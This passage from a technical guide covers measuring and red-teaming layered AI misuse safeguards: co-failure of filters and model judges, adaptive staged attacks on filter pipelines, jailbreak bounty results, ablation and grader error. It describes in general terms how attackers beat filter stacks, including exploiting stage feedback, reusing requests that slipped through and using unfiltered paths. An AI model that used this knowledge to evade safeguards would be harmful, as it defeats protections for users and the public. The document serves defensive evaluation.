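In the first version of their paper, from August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed reported a positive φ for all fifteen pairs and concluded that even safeguards with different mechanisms fail on overlapping inputs. They withdraw this conclusion in the current version.

| | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | One | Three |
| φ between runs with no safeguard | Not measured | 0.620 |
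| φ for the fifteen pairs | 0.30 to 0.75 | 0.49 to 0.65 |
| Six-member stack, predicted breaches | 19% | 47% |
| Six-member stack, measured breaches | 0% | 57% |

The first version attacked each safeguard with different prompts, so it couldn't show that they failed on the same inputs. It also used the same sequence of random choices for different safeguards. If two safeguards neither blocked a candidate nor changed the attacker's goal, the attack ran the same way both times, so φ was bound to be high.

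The result for the six-member stack also reversed. In the first version, the attack found no prompt that got past all six filters, and the paper concluded that measuring filters separately gives operators a conservative estimate of safety. The current version uses a search that works better against strict filters, so the first version probably found no such prompt because its attack was weak.

Summaries of the first version are therefore out of date. Yang's paper contains one, and presents its own results for model judges as reproducing the range from 0.30 to 0.75. Yang's measurements don't depend on that comparison.

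### Rules and model judges

The 1,119 agent actions, such as commands on a computer, came from three collections made for Yang's own project. 560 were dangerous enough to block and 379 were harmless. The rest called only for a warning, and Yang left them out of the error rates. The rule layer matched the text against written patterns. Three of the four judges were Anthropic models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus), and the fourth was an OpenAI model.

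Each filter examined the same actions, so Yang measured co-failure on the same items. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the filters.

Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of the 560 dangerous actions, or 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would be expected to miss 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 29, or 5.2%. The rules missed about 13%, so if their misses were independent of Opus's, both would be expected to miss 1.4%. Both missed seven actions, or 1.3%. The median φ was 0.34 for the six pairs of judges and almost exactly zero for the four pairs that combined the rules with a judge.

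### Counting equivalent layers

Yang turns these figures into a number of *multiplication-equivalent layers*. This is the number of independent filters of the same average strength that would miss as little as the real stack does. For k filters with miss rates p₁ to pₖ,

n = k × ln P(all miss) / (ln p₁ + … + ln pₖ).

If the misses are independent, n equals k. For Haiku and Opus, n = 2 × ln(0.0518) / (2 × ln(0.1054)) = 1.32, so using both judges adds about a third of a layer over using one. For the rules and Opus, n = 2.06, slightly above the 2 that independent misses would give.

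The measure needs a *floor*, the value of n when the filters overlap as much as their miss rates allow. The joint miss rate then equals the smallest individual miss rate. Two equally strong filters have a floor of 1, because the second adds nothing. The floor is higher for unequal filters, because the better one alone counts as more than one layer of average strength.

Yang tested another rule engine, which missed 86% of dangerous actions. When it was paired with the judges, the floors were already 1.83 to 1.88 layers, so a score near 2, which would normally suggest that the filters were almost independent, was almost guaranteed. The pairs' actual scores of 1.91 to 1.97 therefore provide little evidence of whether the engine and the judges miss different actions.

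| Stack | Equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| Any two judges | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.02 to 1.17 |
| The main rules and any judge | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.01 to 1.09 |
| All four judges | 1.65 | 1.13 |

These figures count an action as missed if a filter sends it to a human reviewer. Four judges were worth less than the rules plus one judge. Using judges from different companies helped little. Pairs that included a fifth judge, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored only 1.26 to 1.34. Model judges also make the same mistakes as each other on tasks unrelated to safety. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average φ of 0.391 among nine language models that classified 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

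Yang did not establish that the rules and the judges are independent. A test planned in advance required the odds ratio for each pair to lie between 0.5 and 2, where 1 means independence. No pair passed after correction for multiple tests, and three of the four pairs had too little data to pass even if the true ratio was exactly 1. On another research team's collection of risky commands, the rules and the judges scored only about halfway between the floor and independence. All the filters missed most of these commands, and much of the overlap in their misses was due to some commands being hard for both the rules and the judges.

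### What a filter adds to the others

A filter can be independent of the others and still miss many dangerous actions. The rule layer missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions (52.9%) in the collection involving cloud services and user identities, which the standard rules hadn't been written for, compared with about 6% in each of the other two collections. A filter that misses half of the dangerous actions lets through about half of what the other filters miss, even if it is independent of them.

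Yang then added a pack of rules for cloud services. It reduced the rule layer's miss rate by 20%, but the number of actions missed by both the rules and a given judge didn't change, because the new rules caught only actions that the judges already caught. The rule engine that missed 86% of dangerous actions improved the stack more, since it caught nine that the judges had missed.

A better test is to count the actions a filter catches that the others miss. Yang took each possible group of three judges and added either the rule layer or the remaining judge. Across the four groups, the rules caught 86 actions that all three judges had missed, and the remaining judge caught 22. Some actions are counted more than once, but the comparison is fair because both additions are counted the same way. The result also depends on the mix of actions in Yang's collections, and the rules would have a much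 smaller advantage on cloud services alone.

### When a filter sends an item to review

Yang's results also depend on how requests for human review count. The OpenAI judge made 47 of these requests on dangerous actions, far more than any other filter, and the five conclusions that reversed with the scoring rule had all made it look better:

| Conclusion | Review counts as a catch | Review counts as a miss |
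|---|---|---|
| The judge's own miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Its φ with the other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Comparisons in which rules plus a judge clearly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Dangerous actions it adds to the other three judges | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers in pairs with this judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

Some of these changed in strength but not in direction, so "reversed" slightly overstates the change. The miss rate still changed enough to make the most accurate judge an ordinary one. In a service without reviewers, the operator should count a request for review as a miss.

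### Comparing the two studies

Both studies found that a filter's miss rate alone is a poor guide to what it adds to a stack. Neither determined what share of the overlap comes from difficulty, and therefore how much would remain if all prohibited items were equally hard. Yang's estimates of that share ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on which other filters were used to identify the hard cases and on how reviews were counted.

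The two papers' values of φ aren't comparable. Most of Alotaibi and Ahmed's come from separate attacks, and much of the correlation appears even with no safeguard. Yang's come from a fixed list of actions that every filter examined. The list shows how the filters overlap on dangerous actions that nobody designed to evade them, but an attacker who learned the rules could send only actions that the rules miss. The rule layer would then block none of them, much as Alotaibi and Ahmed's likelihood filter blocked everything from one attack and nothing from another.

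Yang recommends choosing filters by type of mechanism, such as rules and a judge, and then measuring the assembled stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed also recommend measuring the stack, but their data couldn't identify which safeguards were near-substitutes for each other. Yang's results make a mixture of mechanisms a sensible starting point, though Yang compared only written patterns with general-purpose chat models. Most commercial filters are neither, since their developers train them for the task.

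### A procedure for measuring co-failure

An operator can combine the two designs in the following steps.

1. *Fix the conditions.* The operator records the guarded model, the thresholds, the adversary profile and which verdicts count as a stop. If any filter can ask for review, the results need both scoring rules.
2. *Collect the attempts.* These should include prompts that testers adapted to each filter, to the whole pipeline and to the bare model, using more than one kind of attack. The items must not contain hints about the right verdict. In one of Yang's collections, the DeepSeek judge missed seven dangerous actions, but none once it could read a description that a person had written.
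3. *Run the bare model on every attempt.* This shows which attempts would have succeeded with no filter. If testers attack each filter separately, they should also repeat the attack on the bare model at least three times and compare the runs.
4. *Run every filter on every attempt, with blocking switched off.* Otherwise later filters never examine what earlier ones stop. Each filter has to receive its input in the exact form that the map records.
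5. *Log the version of each model that answers.* Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but Claude Opus 4.8 completed 50 of the 112 batches, and for 36 of them only the version log revealed the change.
6. *Repeat part of the test.* When the three Anthropic judges examined actions singly instead of in batches, about one verdict in ten changed. Such inconsistency blurs any measurement of overlap, as does noise in the grading of answers.
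7. *Count the joint misses for each pair*, using only attempts that would have succeeded against the bare model. The operator then calculates φ, its maximum and an interval for the joint miss rate.
8. *Allow for difficulty.* The operator groups the attempts by how often they succeed against the bare model, and checks whether the filters still miss the same ones within each group.
9. *Take out one filter at a time* and count the additional attempts that get through.

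Take the two filters from the previous section whose misses have a φ of 0.4. On 1,000 attempts that succeed against the bare model, they would give these results:

| | Filter B misses | Filter B catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A misses | 68 | 132 | 200 |
| Filter A catches | 32 | 768 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 95% interval for the joint miss rate runs from 5.4% to 8.5%. The two filters together are equivalent to 1.37 independent layers, where the minimum possible is 1.18. Without filter B, another 132 attempts would get through, and without filter A, another 32. If the operator can run only one filter, it should keep B. Whether to keep A as well depends on how many harmless requests it stops and how serious those 32 attempts are.

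The last step before relying on the stack is to run the assembled pipeline on harmless requests and under attack. The table can't replace this test because it describes a fixed set of attempts and stages that change the text may interact.

### Why strong filters are harder to measure

Neither study shows how much the filters of a leading commercial service overlap in what they miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed used two 7-billion-parameter models and single-message attacks. Yang used recent commercial models, but as judges following one general instruction, and without an attacker. Anthropic's probe and classifiers are closer to deployed filters, but its comparison of them correlates their rankings of attacks and doesn't count joint misses.

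Better filters also make co-failure harder to measure. Suppose two filters each miss 1% of attempts. If their misses are independent, both will miss 0.01% of attempts, and if φ is 0.1, both will miss about 0.11%. The second rate is 11 times the first, but 1,000 attempts would probably produce no joint misses at the first rate and about one at the second. The operator would need around 10,000 attempts to tell the two cases apart with any confidence, and the attempts would have to be varied, since thousands of versions of one prompt test little more than one weakness.

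The operator could loosen both thresholds in a test copy of the service to produce more misses, but the φ measured there may not hold at the stricter thresholds. Reporting an upper limit on the joint miss rate is safer. If both filters never miss the same item in 3,000 varied attempts, the joint miss rate is probably below 0.1% for attempts of that kind.

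## Testing the assembled pipeline

To find out how often prohibited content reaches users, the operator has to attack the service as it will actually run. The tests are easiest to interpret in this order:

1. *Freeze the build.* The operator fixes every setting and records it.
2. *Test each stage alone*, while faults are still easy to locate.
3. *Attack the whole pipeline* with adversaries who adapt to it.
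4. *Remove one stage at a time* and repeat the attacks.
5. *Run harmless requests* through the same build.

These tests are one part of the process in the AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. The developer first states its requirements and describes its safeguards, then gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The Institute also recommends that third parties gather or check the evidence.

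### Freezing the build

The test record should include the versions of the model and filters, the thresholds, the operator's standing instructions, the order of the stages, the time limits, any fallback model and the type of account. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the same safeguards in a different order form a different system, so results for one order don't carry over to another. An outside supplier may update a filter during the test, which the operator can detect by sending the same set of requests every morning and comparing the scores.

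Even a frozen build can give different outputs for the same prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 prompts with the model set to choose the most likely token at every step, which should give identical answers, but 6.3% of the responses differed. They traced this to tiny rounding differences that depend on which prompts the computer processes together. When two tokens are almost equally likely, such a difference can change which one the model chooses and all the text after it. The operator should save every output, because a rerun may not reproduce a breach.

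Some defences are meant to change while the service runs. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe a hypothetical developer that retrains its model and filters every 24 hours on newly discovered attacks. They suggest evaluating this patching separately. Otherwise a month-long test would cover about 30 builds, and nobody could tell which one a result applied to.

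### Running the model without its filters

A test with the filters off measures the model rather than the whole pipeline, but testers still need the unfiltered run used to measure co-failure. In *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute asks developers to give independent evaluators a version of the model without refusal training and the ability to switch safeguards on and off.

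Test attempts that would fail even against an unguarded model make a pipeline look stronger than it is. Suppose 20 of 1,000 attempts end in a breach, a rate of 2%. If 500 of the attempts would have failed against an unguarded model, the breach rate among the rest is 4%. Sharma and colleagues avoided this problem in their automated test by discarding prompts that didn't get a harmful answer from a model without refusal training.

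### Choosing an adversary who adapts

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) reports that a staged attack succeeded on 71% of a set of harmful questions, while conventional attacks scored 0% against the same open pipeline. The research organisation FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute first published this result in 2025. An operator who ran only the conventional attacks would have reported no successful attacks. The staged attack worked even though the researchers let the filters flag up to 15% of harmless requests, far more than a commercial service could tolerate.

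Zero successes from standard attacks are therefore little evidence that the pipeline would withstand an adversary who studies it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about individual defences after fully or substantially breaking 12 well-known ones, and argues that a thorough evaluation should include human attackers. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) calls adaptive evaluation a prerequisite for credible safety claims. It cites one defence that failed on every attempt after other researchers made three changes to the attack used in its original evaluation.

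Institutions are still working out common rules for such tests, and an international network of evaluators met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue outlining best practice, according to the AI Security Institute. For now, the operator has to justify its choice of adversary. At a minimum, the testers should know how the pipeline is arranged, have time to learn from failures, and use more than one kind of attack, since Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model resisted one kind far better than the other.

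The operator should also report how much feedback the testers received. In the test by McKenzie and colleagues, the 71% figure depended on the attacker knowing which stage had blocked each failed attempt, which a real service may hide. Giving testers more information than real attackers have makes the test more cautious, but harder to compare with tests that reveal less.

### The Constitutional Classifiers tests of 2025

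The tests by Sharma and colleagues are now mainly of historical interest, since Anthropic has replaced both the models and the filters. They are still a useful example because the paper reports results for human attacks, automated attacks, refusals and compute, though these results come from different builds.

| | Prototype | Improved build |
|---|---|---|
| Model behind the classifiers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
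| Prohibited field | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
| Attack | About 183 active participants | 5,681 prepared attempts of kinds absent from training |
| Outcome | No report answered all ten target questions | Success fell from 86% to under 5% |
| Refusals | About 44% of ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers |
| Additional compute | Not reported | 23.7% |

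For the prototype, Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants and offered up to $15,000 for an attack that got answers to all ten questions. Participants received a description of the system. For most of the programme, they could resubmit an attack once after learning which of its answers had passed. A language model scored each answer against a list of expected details, and an answer passed if it scored at least half the average for an unguarded model's answers.

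None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six across all their reports. Using usage logs and participants' own estimates, the researchers put the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They acknowledge that the participants' estimates may have inflated the total.

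This is good evidence that the prototype was hard to beat on every question at once, but much weaker evidence that it kept any particular answer secret. Over 30 reports passed on the easiest question, though only four did on the hardest. An operator who considers a single answer harmful should use the results for individual questions.

The prototype resisted attacks, but it also refused almost half of all ordinary traffic, which no commercial service could accept. The improved build refused far less, but the evidence for its strength came from attempts written in advance. The human trial doesn't show how long the improved build would have lasted against people who could adapt to it. Anthropic later ran human attacks on filters with low refusal rates, including the exchange classifier and the cascades described earlier.

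### Removing one stage at a time

Take the 1,000 prohibited requests from the earlier calculation, of which 40 ended in a breach. Suppose the operator replays them with one stage missing each time:

| Build | Breaches |
|---|---|
| All three stages | 40 |
| Without the input filter | 60 |
| Without the model's refusals | 60 |
| Without the output filter | 100 |

The input filter blocks 800 of the requests, but the other two stages would have stopped 780 of those. At 100 prohibited requests a day, removing the filter would lead to about two more breaches but would also let through up to 5,000 more harmless requests. The operator would probably keep a filter meant to block weapons recipes but remove one meant to block mild profanity.

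The table also shows that if the output filter failed open during an outage, the breach rate would rise from 4% to 10%. The operator can use this figure to decide how much spare capacity the filter needs. To measure the service without refusals, the operator needs a version of the model that hasn't had refusal training, which an outside supplier may not provide.

Sharma and colleagues made a similar comparison on a random tenth of the queries from their human trial. Attacks succeeded on about 16% of these queries with no safeguards, 14% with refusal training, 2% with an input classifier as well, and 0.5% with both input and output classifiers. These figures suggest that most of the reduction came from the classifiers. The output classifier was tested only alongside the input classifier, so the comparison doesn't show how well it would have worked without it.

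Replaying old attempts also understates how dangerous a weakened build would be. The researchers think the 16% was low because participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the filters, so even an unguarded model often gave answers of little use. Someone facing that model would have asked directly and learned much more. Replays can still show which stage stopped which attempt, but testers should attack at least the most likely weakened builds afresh.

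### Harmless requests through the same build

The operator then sends harmless requests through the complete pipeline, with the same thresholds and versions that the attackers faced. Alotaibi and Ahmed showed with their assembled stack that adding up refusals from separate stages can't replace this run.

Sharma and colleagues tested the improved build on 5,000 conversations from ordinary traffic. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 additional refusals. The increase was larger for questions about chemistry, the field the filters covered, so the operator should also test the groups of harmless users it named in advance.

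The increase in false refusals over the unguarded model leaves out the model's own refusals. It doesn't matter to the user which stage refused, so the operator should also publish the total false-refusal rate. If the hypothetical service refused 90 of 5,000 harmless requests, this rate would be 1.8%, with a 95% interval from about 1.5% to 2.2%.

### How many attempts are enough

Suppose testers make 3,000 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true breach rate were u, the probability of this result would be (1 − u)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of u at which this probability falls to 5%:

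(1 − u)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so u ≈ 0.1%.

If n attempts produce no breach, the upper confidence limit on the breach rate is about 3/n, which is 1% after 300 attempts and 0.01% after 30,000. The same rule applies to refusals of harmless requests, so a service that answers all 200 questions from toxicologists may still refuse up to about 1.5% of such questions.

For the invented service, a limit of 0.1% would mean at most one breach every ten days on average, provided that its 100 daily prohibited requests resembled the test attempts. A new kind of attack comes from a different distribution, so the limit doesn't apply to it, however many old attempts were tested.

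Attempts are often not fully independent. If 3,000 attempts consist of 100 prompts with 30 trivial variations each, and all variations of a prompt succeed or fail together, the test contains only 100 independent observations. The upper limit is then about 3%, not 0.1%. Real attempts are usually partly correlated. In a statistical model of Alotaibi and Ahmed's results, the target (the harmful behaviour the attacker asked for) accounted for 69% of the variation in success on their main model. The operator should therefore spread attempts over many targets and calculate the interval by target.

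Comparing two builds takes more data than checking one. If an update halves the breach rate from 0.6% to 0.3%, the operator needs about 7,800 independent attempts on each build for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. The AI Security Institute's optstop tool, released in 2026, continues an evaluation where the results are uncertain and stops it where they are precise enough. This can save a lot of computation, but the operator should fix the stopping rule in advance to avoid the temptation to stop when the result looks good.

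If testers find a breach and the operator retrains a filter on it, repeating the same attempt shows only whether the filter has learned that example. Testers need to make new attempts against the repaired build, and they cannot count earlier clean results towards the upper limit on its breach rate.

### What persistence does to a small breach rate

If each independent attempt has a 0.6% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts succeeds at least once with probability

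1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰ ≈ 45%.

This assumes that all targets are equally difficult. Suppose instead that each attempt has a 6% chance of success against a tenth of the targets and no chance against the rest. The average is still 0.6%, but an attacker who makes 100 attempts at one randomly chosen target succeeds only about 10% of the time.

| Attempts at one target | Every target at 0.6% | A tenth of targets at 6%, the rest at zero |
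|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 10 | 5.8% | 4.6% |
| 100 | 45% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 10% |

Tests with few attempts per target can hardly distinguish these services. The second is much safer against an attacker who wants one particular recipe, but its advantage is smaller against an attacker who would accept any of several recipes. If this attacker divides 100 attempts equally among ten randomly chosen targets, the chance of at least one success is about 38%.

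Testers have to attack the same targets repeatedly to tell the two cases apart. With 30 attempts at each of 100 targets, both services would have about 18 breaches, spread across about 17 targets in the first service and about 8 in the second. Repetition makes the estimate of the average less precise, because the test covers fewer targets.

Real attackers also learn, so their later attempts may succeed more often than their first. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have a 6.7% chance of success. The same result could arise if half the targets were easy and half impossible, or if attackers usually succeeded only after several failures. The operator should measure success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts,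 because extrapolating from the first attempt requires assumptions that are probably wrong.

For human attackers, hours are often a better measure of effort than attempts. Clymer and colleagues propose plotting, for each tester, the total number of prohibited requests fulfilled after each hour of work. They want the testers to be more competent on average than the attackers of concern, with similar resources and a good reason to try. Computer Weekly reported that testers at the AI Security Institute needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak for newer models, up from minutes for earlier ones. The testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

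Account bans complicate a test that measures attacks in hours, because a tester who keeps losing accounts spends less time attacking. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest telling testers when the service would have banned them and adding the time it takes to get a new account, as measured by a separate team. If a tester worked for 30 hours and would have lost 12 accounts, and each account takes two hours to replace, the attack would count as 54 hours. The estimate is too high if attackers can buy accounts in bulk, so the separate team has to look for cheap ways to get them.

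### When the grader is wrong

All these rates depend on a grader, the person or model that decides whether an output counts as a breach. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave a language model the same grading request twice, with settings meant to make its answers repeatable. In 4.7% of 6,474 such pairs, it called the output a breach only once. An error of that size hardly affects a comparison between breach rates of 3% and 74%, but it could completely hide the difference between 0.6% and 0.3%.

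The grader also declined to judge 240 of 8,003 responses, mostly from successful attacks. A program that treated every missing verdict as "no breach" would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points for most of the safeguards. With no safeguard, for example, it would have reported a success rate of 66% instead of 74%.

Alotaibi and Ahmed used several remedies that an operator can copy:

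- *Keep one verdict for each exact text*, so that two builds with identical outputs get identical results.
- *Ask the grader five times* and use the majority verdict, but save all five votes.
- *Record missing verdicts separately* and report the breach rate with all of them counted as breaches and then with none.
- *Use a second grader* from another developer for outputs that the first won't judge. Theirs answered every time and found 167 breaches among the 240.
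- *Have a person check a sample* without seeing the grader's verdict or which safeguard produced the output.

Repeated votes reduce random errors but don't correct a grader that consistently misses a certain kind of breach. One of the researchers read 618 responses, most of them chosen because they were hard to judge, and counted 494 breaches, while the automated graders had counted 402. Replacing the automated verdicts with the human ones raised measured attack success by up to 6 points per safeguard. The human verdicts aren't certain either, because they came from one person with a stake in the study. On rereading 124 of the responses, the researcher gave the same verdict 93% of the time.

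Graders can also count too many breaches, especially when testers earn money from a high score. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful participants in their trial had mainly exploited the scoring, which rewarded long, technically detailed answers. The researchers think many of these answers were much less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest. An operator who pays for breaches should have an expert read the winning answers before counting them as filter failures.

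A strong pipeline blocks most attempts, which leaves few outputs for people to judge. If 60 of 3,000 attempts put text on the user's screen, people can read all 60. They should read everything the user received, including the start of any answer that a filter later stopped.

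## Setting limits for each stage and writing the security argument

An operator can't judge a measured breach rate without a limit to compare it with. Suppose the operator of the invented text service will tolerate one breach and 20,000 false refusals a day. If the service receives 100 prohibited requests and 999,900 harmless ones a day, the limits are a 1% residual breach rate and a 2% false-refusal rate. The people who maintain each stage then need their own limits.

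### Dividing the limits among the stages

Stage limits that multiply to the overall breach limit do not guarantee that the pipeline meets it, because the stages may miss the same requests. For example, taking the cube root of the 1% breach limit allows each of the three stages to miss up to 21.5% of prohibited requests. If all three missed the same 21.5%, there would be more than 21 breaches a day with every stage inside its limit. The miss rates of the service's own stages multiply to 0.6%, which is within the breach limit, but 4% of the prohibited requests in the replay ended in a breach, or four a day.

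Limits of this kind also reward teams for fixing the wrong misses. A team can get its filter's miss rate under 21.5% by fixing the easiest misses, which are often requests that another stage would stop anyway.

Limits on the conditional rates are safe because the product of those rates is exactly the overall failure rate. In the replay, a tenth of the prohibited requests led to an answer that reached the output filter, which missed 40% of those answers. If the earlier stages stay the same, the output filter may miss at most 10% of them. To show with 95% confidence that an improved filter meets this limit, the operator could allow no more than four misses in 100 such answers, which take about 1,000 prohibited requests to produce.

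An operator that can't measure conditional rates could instead require one stage to miss no more than 1% by itself, which is enough in a veto pipeline.

The limit on false refusals is easier to divide among stages. If no stage changes what later stages receive, the pipeline's false refusal rate is at most the sum of the stages' rates, or 1.8%. That leaves room for stricter thresholds to refuse about 2,000 more harmless requests a day. The operator can also move refusals from one filter to another. Suppose that flagging 1,000 more harmless requests a day at the output filter would prevent 0.8 breaches, and flagging 1,000 fewer at the input filter would allow 0.3 more. Making both changes would prevent half a breach a day without adding refusals. The operator can repeat this until no exchange reduces breaches further, measuring the whole pipeline each time.

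### Adding, moving or removing a stage

The operator first decides how many false refusals it would accept to prevent one breach. Call this number h. It should be much larger for weapon recipes than for profanity. A stage is then worth having if

h × (b − f) > r + d,

where, per day,

- b is the number of breaches the stage prevents in the assembled pipeline;
- f is the number of breaches that its own failures are likely to cause;
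- r is the number of harmless requests that only this stage refuses;
- d is the number of harmless users who give up because of the added delay.

The tests with one stage removed supply b for the existing stages. The table leaves out f and d.

| Stage | Breaches prevented per day | Harmless requests stopped per day | Refusals per breach prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | 2 | Up to 5,000 | Up to 2,500 |
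| Model's own refusal | 2 | Up to 10,000 | Up to 5,000 |
| Output filter | 6 | Up to 3,000 | Up to 500 |

These figures apply to removing one stage while the others stay. Without either filter, only the model's refusals would remain, and 30 of the 100 daily prohibited requests would succeed. That is 26 more breaches than now, not the eight that a reader might infer from the table. The operator should therefore remove one stage at a time and recalculate after each removal. A filter that seems almost redundant may be needed when another one fails.

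Suppose a vendor offers a second output filter. On the replayed requests it catches 15 of the 40 breaches, so b = 1.5. The operator estimates f = 0.1, r = 2,000 and d = 800, which gives 2,800 / 1.4 = 2,000 lost answers per breach prevented. But 40 breaches is a small sample, and at the lower end of the 95% interval b is about 0.9, which raises the result to 3,500. A cautious operator would use the higher figure, then run new attacks on the pipeline with the filter in place before buying it.

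The rule does not use the filter's own miss rate. For a service that already used Yang's model judges, b would have been zero for the additional cloud rules, because those rules caught nothing that the judges had missed.

If a filter only passes or blocks items and reads the same text in either position, moving it doesn't change which items get through, because an item still has to pass every stage. The operator can then order the filters by compute and delay alone. If the filter reads different text in its new position, or another stage rewrites the text in between, the operator should treat the move as removing one filter and adding another.

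### Certifying each stage on held-out data

Conformal risk control is a statistical method that limits a system's expected error using a finite set of labelled cases. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends it to systems with several stages. The extension was designed for accuracy, not safety. In the paper's cascade, a small language model produces an answer and a confidence score. If the score reaches a threshold, the user gets that answer. Otherwise the question goes to a larger model.

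The method counts each wrong answer against the stage that accepted it. If a stage accepts 10 of 100 questions and gets 2 wrong, its error rate on accepted answers is 20%, but its contribution is 2% because the method divides by all 100 questions. At most one stage accepts each question, so the contributions add up exactly to the system's rate of accepted errors, however strongly the stages' errors correlate.

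The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer chooses a total budget α, divides it into local budgets α₁, α₂ and so on, and finds thresholds that keep each stage within its budget on one set of data. Several divisions can go forward as candidates, but their budgets and thresholds are now fixed.
2. A second set of data decides between the candidates, by cost and accuracy.
3. For each stage k, the developer runs the whole cascade on a fresh set of n questions and counts the m errors charged to that stage. The stage passes if (m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ αₖ.
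4. The developer deploys the cascade only if every stage passes, and otherwise uses a fallback chosen in advance.

The added 1 in the third step counts the next question as an error. If the stage still passes, errors make up at most αₖ of all n + 1 cases. The proof assumes that the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning the next question is equally likely to be any one of them, so its expected error is also at most αₖ.

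Sun and colleagues tested a cascade of three models on three benchmarks. These are the results for MMLU, a collection of exam questions, at two total budgets:

| Model | Budget, α = 45% | Charge | Budget, α = 30% | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 26.3% | 25.7% | 18.2% | 35.4% |
| Middle | 13.2% | 12.9% | 8.1% | 21.3% |
| Largest | 5.5% | 2.1% | 3.7% | 0.5% |

The cascade passed at 45% but failed at 30% because of the two smaller models, as the table shows. On a set of school mathematics problems with a budget of 25%, the charges added up to only 18.2%, but the cascade still failed because the largest model made 11 errors on 384 questions, one too many to pass.

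A certified cascade can be a worse design than a single model. On all three benchmarks, the middle model alone was more accurate than the certified cascade and cost less. The guarantee is an average over repeated uses of the whole procedure, including those in which the cascade fails and nobody deploys it, so a particular cascade that passes can still exceed its budget. Answers from a fallback count as zero error by definition, so a service that sends flagged requests to an older model would have to measure that model's breaches separately.

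The sum works only when each error belongs to one stage. In an escalation cascade of safety filters it does, because a missed item was passed either by the first tier or by the second. In a veto pipeline, a breach needs every stage to miss, so there is no single stage to charge. False refusals in a veto pipeline do fit, since a refused request stops at exactly one place. The invented service could certify its 2% limit on three separate samples of 10,000 harmless requests:

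| Stage | Local budget | Requests it stopped | (m + 1) / (n + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | 0.55% | 50 | 0.51% |
| Model's own refusal | 1.05% | 100 | 1.01% |
| Output filter | 0.40% | 30 | 0.31% |

All three pass. Because each sample goes through the assembled pipeline, the counts include refusals that arise only when stages interact. Small budgets need large samples, since a stage with no errors in n cases still has a charge of 1 / (n + 1). A budget of 0.1% therefore needs at least 999 cases.

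For ordinary traffic, this guarantee is useful as long as future users resemble those in the samples. Sun and colleagues leave changes in the population to future work. An operator that buys its pipeline may also be unable to recalibrate the stages. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) examines what such an operator can certify from audit data alone, and finds that a fixed threshold gives no certified warning when exchangeability fails.

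An adaptive adversary deliberately violates the assumption that real requests come from the same population as the test requests. Suppose a pipeline lets through 10 of 999 prohibited test requests, so that it passes with a budget of 1.1%. An attacker who finds one request like those 10 can send it repeatedly, and nearly every attempt may end in a breach. The 1.1% doesn't limit this attacker's success rate, because the attacker chose the request based on how the pipeline behaves instead of drawing it at random. The operator therefore still needs the results of adaptive attacks.

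### A fault tree for the text service

The rates so far assume that the service is working properly. A fault tree starts from the event the operator wants to prevent and lists the separate ways it can happen. In the hypothetical service, a breach can occur in four states. The states' shares add up to 100%, so the operator can add their contributions.

| Branch | What has to happen | Share of prohibited requests | Breach rate in this state | Breaches per day | Basis |
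|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint miss | All stages work as intended and all miss | 93.9% | 4% | 3.76 | Measured by replay |
| Input filter outage | The filter times out and fails open; the other two stages miss | 1% | 6% | 0.06 | Share from logs, rate from tests without the filter |
| Drifted threshold | A model update doubles the output filter's conditional miss rate, and all stages miss | 5% | 8% | 0.40 | Judgement |
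| Path without filters | The request arrives where neither filter runs, and the model complies | 0.1% | 30% | 0.03 | Share is judgement, rate measured |

The total is about 4.25 breaches a day. A breach in any branch requires several events to happen together, and multiplying their separate probabilities as if they were independent would repeat the cube-root mistake. Each breach rate in the table is therefore for the whole pipeline in that state.

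The measured branch currently accounts for most breaches. If the operator reduced the breach rate in normal running to 1% and the other branches stayed the same, those branches would cause about a third of all breaches, and most of that third would be estimated from guesses about drift. The next improvement should then be a quicker check after model updates, which would also replace a guess with a measurement.

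The shares assume that attackers don't know which state the service is in. Someone who discovers the unfiltered path will send every request through it and succeed 30% of the time. Against a persistent outsider, the operator should look at the highest breach rate in the table, even though that path contributes least to the total.

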